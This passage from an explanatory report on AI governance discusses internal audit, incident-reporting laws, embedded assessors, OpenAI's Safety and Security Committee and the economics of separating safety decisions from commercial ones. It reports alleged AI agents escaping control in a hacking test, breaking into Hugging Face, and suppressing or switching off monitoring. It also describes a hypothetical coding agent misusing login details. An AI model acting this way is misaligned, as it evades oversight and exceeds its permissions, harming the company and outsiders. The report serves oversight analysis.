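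Several developers have since changed their policies. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, and OpenAI published its governance framework in May. OpenAI's framework names more of the responsible people and commits the company to a yearly assessment, with a remedy for any breach of the European code. But it names no chief risk officer or internal auditor, and says OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts. The additions would probably raise OpenAI's governance score without closing the gaps that Stelling and colleagues thought most important.

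### What an internal auditor would check

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers use internal auditors to check safety and security together. Banks use internal auditors as the last of their three lines of defense. These auditors report to the board, so managers cannot easily suppress their findings.

At the time, AI developers mostly paid outsiders to test particular models or certify their information security. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone independently checked how the whole organisation made decisions. They distinguish three levels of audit.

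| Level | What auditors would examine | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities are valid and classifiers work | Quickly, as models and jailbreaks change | High |
| System | Access to weights, logs, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Release approvals, reporting to the board and who can override a decision | Slowest | Low |

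Technical evaluation covers most of the first level but little of the other two. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, ExploitGym measured how well OpenAI's models could hack. An auditor would instead have asked whom one team had to tell when it found agents on the internet in May, whether the on-call staff could stop a test without a manager's permission, and whether anyone had ever stopped one. None of these questions requires an expert in machine learning, and the answers might have prevented the break-in.

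An auditor could also look for signs of commercial pressure. If safety reviews took 20 days on average, but only eight when the company had already announced a launch date, the board would know to ask why. The shorter reviews might have a good explanation, such as simpler models.

Auditors would need to see sensitive material, which adds to security risk. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, having them work in secure rooms, and limiting how long they have access and how much they can retrieve. They favour a mixed team, with a chief audit executive inside the company and outside specialists for technical work.

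Audits are also hard to time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of one model would cover a product the company had already replaced, probably more than once. Annual checks make more sense for governance, which changes slowly. A serious incident might also need its own quick review.

Independence may be the hardest part to achieve. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier warning from AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett that auditors could struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies still run by their founders. An auditor at Anthropic, for instance, would report to a board whose members work with founders who hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Power's criticism of banks also applies, since staff may learn to produce the forms that auditors want. Staff would find it harder to satisfy an auditor with paperwork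 if the auditor watched an emergency exercise.

Selling shares to the public may make internal audit more common at AI developers. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, though it mainly covers accounts and ordinary business controls. Anthropic is now listed, and OpenAI may follow in 2027. The auditors they hire to check revenue figures could also check release approvals if the boards ask them to.

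### What the law counts as an incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers both catastrophic risks and the security of unreleased model weights. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice with a Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, so it must show compliance another way.

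The laws differ on which failures a developer must report. The table shows the New York bill as the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law but kept the 72-hour deadline.

| | What counts as an incident | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Theft of weights, or loss of control of a model, that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
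| New York, June 2025 bill | Critical harm; or theft of weights, failed controls, unauthorised use or a model acting on its own, if it shows that critical harm has become more likely | 72 hours |
| EU code | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; or a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

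If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would have to report the theft within five days under the European code. In California, the developer would not have to report it until it led to death or injury, even though early warning is most useful before then. The original New York bill would have covered the theft if it made a disaster more likely.

The Hugging Face break-in does not clearly fit California's definition either. Nobody died or was injured, so most of the categories do not apply. The last one might, if OpenAI's agents deceived the company to evade its controls. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test was "meant to provoke" an escape and how much the incident raised the risk of a catastrophe. The break-in fits Europe's category of serious cybersecurity breaches better, but the code covers models on the European market, and OpenAI never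 intended to release the research model that did most of the damage.

None of the three treats a developer's own losses as a risk to manage. Under California's law, a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Among these, a developer close to bankruptcy has the same duties as one with plenty of cash, even if it is about to dismiss its security team. The European code goes slightly further by requiring companies that sign it to give the people responsible for these risks enough money, staff and computing power.

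The laws also create a commercial risk, but the direct penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer breaches its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a breach. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly about $40 billion a year in August 2026, so $1 million was about 13 minutes of revenue. Lawsuits, lost customers and orders to stop selling a model are much stronger reasons to comply.

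The fines may also encourage vague policies. A company can almost never break a promise to "consider" pausing training, so it risks less by making that promise than by committing to pause in a specific situation. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting a minimum level of detail in these policies, as the European code partly does.

### Assessors inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

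Outside evaluators usually test a finished model for a short time before its release. Embedded assessors can follow a project for months, read internal discussions and see which warnings the company ignored. They could examine some of the same questions as an internal auditor without depending on the developer for their careers.

The companies kept some control over what these assessors can publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though the company can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. There are good reasons for both powers, since a report might describe a flaw that attackers could use. But a delay can matter as much as a deletion, because customers and regulators will have made their decisions without a report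 on a model's dangers that comes out two months after the release.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits the staff's access better than their power. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank cannot send them away. AI assessors need the developer's permission to be there, and they cannot stop a release. They have some protection, because a developer that withdrew permission after a critical report would attract suspicion.

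Because METR works at both companies, it could more easily recognise a problem at one that it has already seen at the other. It would have to do so without passing on trade secrets, and a mistake in its methods could affect its work at both. The assessors' announced purpose is to examine models and safeguards, not the developers' finances. An assessor might see that a safety team had lost ten engineers without learning that the company had moved them because it was short of money.

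## Should safety and security decisions be kept apart from commercial ones?

An AI developer needs someone who can see all its risks at once, because separate teams miss how those risks are connected. But if the same people weigh safety against revenue, they may accept dangers that fall mostly on outsiders. A developer can avoid much of both problems by sharing information widely and giving the power to stop a release to people who are not responsible for sales. OpenAI agreed to a rule like this in 2025, but has published little about how it works.

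### The case for managing the risks together

Separate teams can each do their own job well and still leave the company exposed. Suppose a developer's board receives three requests in three different months (the figures are illustrative):

- The safety team wants $40 million for a system that records what AI agents do inside the company.
- The security team wants $35 million for a system that records who uses the company's servers, including agents.
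- The sales team wants $25 million for a faster sign-up process that drops an identity check.

A board that considers each request alone might approve all three. If it considered them together, it might notice that one $50 million recording system would serve both teams and save $25 million. It might also learn that the misuse team relies on the identity check to keep banned customers from opening new accounts.

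Cascades are even easier to miss. If the security and finance teams do not know that a model tends to work around restrictions, the security team has no reason to strengthen the systems the model could reach, and the finance team will not set aside money for a pause.

AI Frontiers recommends that developers copy financial institutions, where each type of risk has one owner and the owners meet regularly as a committee. Because the committee sees all the risks, it can quickly spot new threats and chances to cooperate. The owners it proposes for AI would cover harms such as malware and discrimination, so a developer would have to add an owner for revenue.

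OpenAI moved towards integration in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made coordination harder. He said safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Fixing a fault during training is usually easier than fixing one found the week before a launch. But one executive now has to deliver research progress and decide when to slow it down for safety.

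### The case for keeping them apart

When a developer lists safety and commercial risks in the same register, managers can trade one for the other. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $400 million in sales and remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cost it $500 billion. The expected loss from the accident is $500 million, so the delay is worthwhile. If someone persuades the safety team that the chance is 1 in 2,000, the expected loss falls to $250 million and the company releases the model on time.

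Nobody could prove either estimate wrong, but the sales forecast is harder to dispute because it is based on past launches. People who want to launch will therefore argue about the safety estimate. They will usually appear to have been right, because a 1-in-1,000 accident rarely happens.

Investors may add to the pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might judge Anthropic too slow even if it had been right to wait. Investors cannot easily outvote Anthropic's founders, but a lower share price would still make raising money more expensive.

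California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, blaming the Hugging Face break-in on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claim. Similar incidents at other developers don't settle it, because those developers face the same commercial pressure.

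### When a company can cause more harm than it can pay for

The economic argument for separating these decisions applies even if nobody behaves badly. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, which is realistic given that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Suppose also that releasing a model now has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and that a delay costing the company $2 billion would remove the danger.

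- Society's expected loss is 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion.
- The company's expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, because it cannot lose more than it is worth.

The company could not pay a court judgment for the full harm, so the remaining $4 billion of expected loss falls on victims who would never receive compensation. The delay therefore looks wasteful to the company but worthwhile to everyone else. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

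The company would choose the delay only if the chance of disaster were above 0.2%, but society would benefit from it at any chance above 0.04%. Between those figures, an honest and well-informed board that counted only the company's losses would reject a delay that would benefit the public.

The real difference could be smaller, because directors and shareholders would suffer from a catastrophe too, and large investors usually own many other companies that it would damage. The difference could be larger if victims were unable to prove which model had harmed them. The $2 billion is the cost to the company, and the cost to society could be lower or higher. Some of the lost sales would go to rivals, but customers would have to wait for a model that might be worth more to them than its price.

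Liability, insurance and regulation can each change the company's sum.

| Arrangement | Company's expected cost if it releases now | Cost of delay | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability for harm to outsiders | $0 | $2 billion | Release |
| Liability for all harm, up to the company's value | $1 billion | $2 billion | Release |
| The same liability, plus compulsory insurance for the other $4 trillion | $5 billion | $2 billion | Delay |
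| The same liability, plus a $1.5 billion fine for skipping the delay | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | Delay |

Raising the damages for a catastrophe would achieve nothing, because the company could not pay them. A court could instead penalise smaller incidents that come from the same carelessness. If each release had a 5% chance of such an incident, a penalty of $80 billion would add $4 billion to the expected cost of each release. But few courts would order a company to pay $80 billion for an incident that did little damage.

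California's lawsuit shows how uncertain such penalties are. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, but $50 billion if it counted one violation by each for every one of 10 million misled users. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations, but these may be hard to identify at a company that had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter.

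Compulsory insurance would work only if delaying lowered the company's premium. Otherwise the company would pay the $4 billion premium either way and still save $2 billion by not delaying. No private insurer could pay a $4 trillion claim, so a government would have to guarantee most of it.

A regulator needs much less money to change the decision. Any fine above $1 billion would be enough in this example, but California's maximum of $1 million for each breach of a developer's framework would not. However, the regulator has to judge the danger correctly. If the true chance of disaster were 0.01%, the regulator would be forcing the company to spend $2 billion to prevent an expected loss of $500 million.

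Ring-fencing leaves the company's costs as they are and changes what the people making the decision may take into account.

### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit foundation. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* explains that directors of such a corporation must consider society as well as shareholders, but normally decide for themselves how to weigh the two. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated a stricter rule before agreeing not to oppose the change.

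On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity.

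The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out how the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can enforce this. The right-hand column lists the evidence that would show whether each term works.

| Term | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| The committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | The contract that defines which actions need approval |
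| It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow it | The dates, lengths and reasons of past delays |
| Its chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all board meetings and receives the directors' information | When the chair learned of each serious incident |
| The company must provide the foundation with reasonable staff, research and models free of charge, and the foundation's board settles disagreements | The number of people who work full-time for the committee |
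| The company must publish a yearly report, and its senior staff must meet California officials every quarter | Whether the report describes particular decisions |

The rule binds directors and committee members, not the thousands of employees who make most decisions. For example, it did not cover the on-call staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue in June 2026. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict. According to Not For Private Gain's September 2026 update, OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". If a cut to the monitoring budget counted as a financial matter rather than a safety one, directors could consider shareholders' interests when approving it.

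Directors could also follow the rule and still favour speed. They might argue that an early release benefits humanity, or that its revenue will pay for later safety work. The foundation also has a financial interest. It received about 26% of the company's shares and will get more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly.

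Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for delays twice, had met no resistance, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. His testimony does not establish how long the delays lasted or how much revenue they cost, so it is weak evidence that the committee would stop a very profitable release.

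The overlap between the two boards is another reason for doubt. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners. The exceptions are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Directors who sit on both boards have to ignore shareholders' interests in some discussions and protect them in others.

Written records would provide the best test. Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to require the committee to document its reasons when it makes each important decision. An investigator could then look for releases where the safety evidence was weak and a lot of money was at stake, and check what the committee knew and discussed. Minutes written after an incident would be much less useful.

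California can take disputes over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court. It filed its November lawsuit there, but the reported claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, not breach of the memorandum. The case could still make the committee's records public, as Musk's lawsuit did with Kolter's testimony.

### What a ring-fenced body may lack

A committee can act only on the information it receives. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). That board was separate from Kolter's committee, but any reviewer who relies on executives for information could be misled in the same way.

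Executives may not know either. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Xinhua reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes before the Hugging Face break-in.

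Kolter's committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. The memorandum entitles the foundation to borrow the company's employees, but an employee who expects to return to a product team may hesitate to recommend delaying that team's launch. A separate budget for permanent staff would give the committee more independence.

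Influence is harder to guarantee. If a committee first sees a model when it is finished, the company has already spent the money and announced the launch, so the committee can only approve the model or cause an expensive delay. Safety staff who work with the researchers can suggest a cheaper change months earlier. This is the best part of Chen's argument, and it applies even if someone else makes the final decision.

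### Three designs for one release decision

Suppose a developer plans to release a coding agent on May 1. In 1,000 test runs, the agent used login details without permission four times. Customers would run it a million times a day, so the same rate would mean 4,000 unauthorised logins daily.

The safety team could retrain the agent in eight weeks. The security team could partly fix the problem in two weeks by giving the agent login details that expire within minutes. Each week of delay would cost $60 million in sales, and a lender can demand early repayment if the developer misses a sales target at the end of June. The table shows what might happen under the two extremes and three designs between them.

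| Design | Who decides | Likely decision | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully joint | A committee of safety, security and finance executives | Release on May 1 with a warning to customers | None |
| Fully separate | A safety body that sees only the test results | Retrain for eight weeks | $480 million |
| Shared information, separate authority | The heads of safety and security, after hearing from every team | Wait two weeks for expiring logins | $120 million |
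| Veto outside the revenue line | Executives propose a plan, and an independent committee can reject it | Reject the May 1 release, then accept the two-week plan | $120 million or more |
| Limit fixed in advance | A rule allows at most one unauthorised login per 1,000 runs | Retrain for eight weeks | $480 million |

**Shared information with separate authority** gives the best result here because the people who decide know about the security team's remedy, and the finance team learns about the delay early enough to negotiate with the lender. However, hearing the $480 million figure might sway the heads of safety and security. To prevent this, they could write down which plans are safe enough before finance presents its figures, then choose the cheapest of those plans. Their pay and promotion should also not depend on sales, or their authority would not be separate in practice.

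**A committee veto outside the revenue line** needs fewer experts, because the committee only judges the plans it receives. But its decisions depend heavily on how executives describe the problem. It might approve a plan after hearing of "a handful of unusual test results" but not after hearing of "4,000 unauthorised logins a day". A veto also does not produce a better plan. Judging by Kolter's account, asking questions can matter as much as formally blocking a release, so the committee should be able to question engineers directly. Its members also need protection from dismissal, because rejecting several launches will make enemies.

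**A limit fixed in advance** is the hardest to dispute when a launch decision is due. Managers set it before they know which launch it will delay, so they have less reason to make it lenient. In this example it is also too rigid, because it is based on how often the agent misuses login details and doesn't account for a remedy that would reduce the damage.

Managers could also get around the limit by repeating the test until the agent passes. An agent that misuses login details twice per 1,000 runs on average, double the limit, would pass one 1,000-run test by luck about 41% of the time, and at least one of three about 79% of the time. The rule therefore has to specify how many tests to run and require staff to count all of them.

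Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's framework set a threshold for critical hacking ability but did not list the safeguards that a model above it would need, so OpenAI had to work them out after Astra came close to the threshold. In that position, a developer under commercial pressure could decide that whatever safeguards it had ready were sufficient.

Published limits are easier for outsiders to enforce, at least in principle. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have broken California's AI safety law by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Outsiders could not make a comparable complaint about a committee's private judgement.

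A developer could combine the three designs. It could set fixed limits for a few catastrophic dangers, specify the safeguards each danger requires, and give an independent committee a veto over cases the limits did not anticipate. Safety, security and finance staff would share information about all of these risks. The finance team would decide how to pay for a delay, but not whether to delay. If the developer in the example kept $500 million in reserve and negotiated a looser sales target before it needed one, it could afford even the eight-week delay.

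The case for separate authority over safety decisions is strongest when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when the victims would struggle to make it pay at all. Not every safety decision needs this separation. For example, if a faulty model might cause $500 million of harm to customers who could sue for all of it, a $1 trillion company would bear the full cost and have good reason to prevent the harm. Its executives could weigh that risk against sales as they do other business risks.
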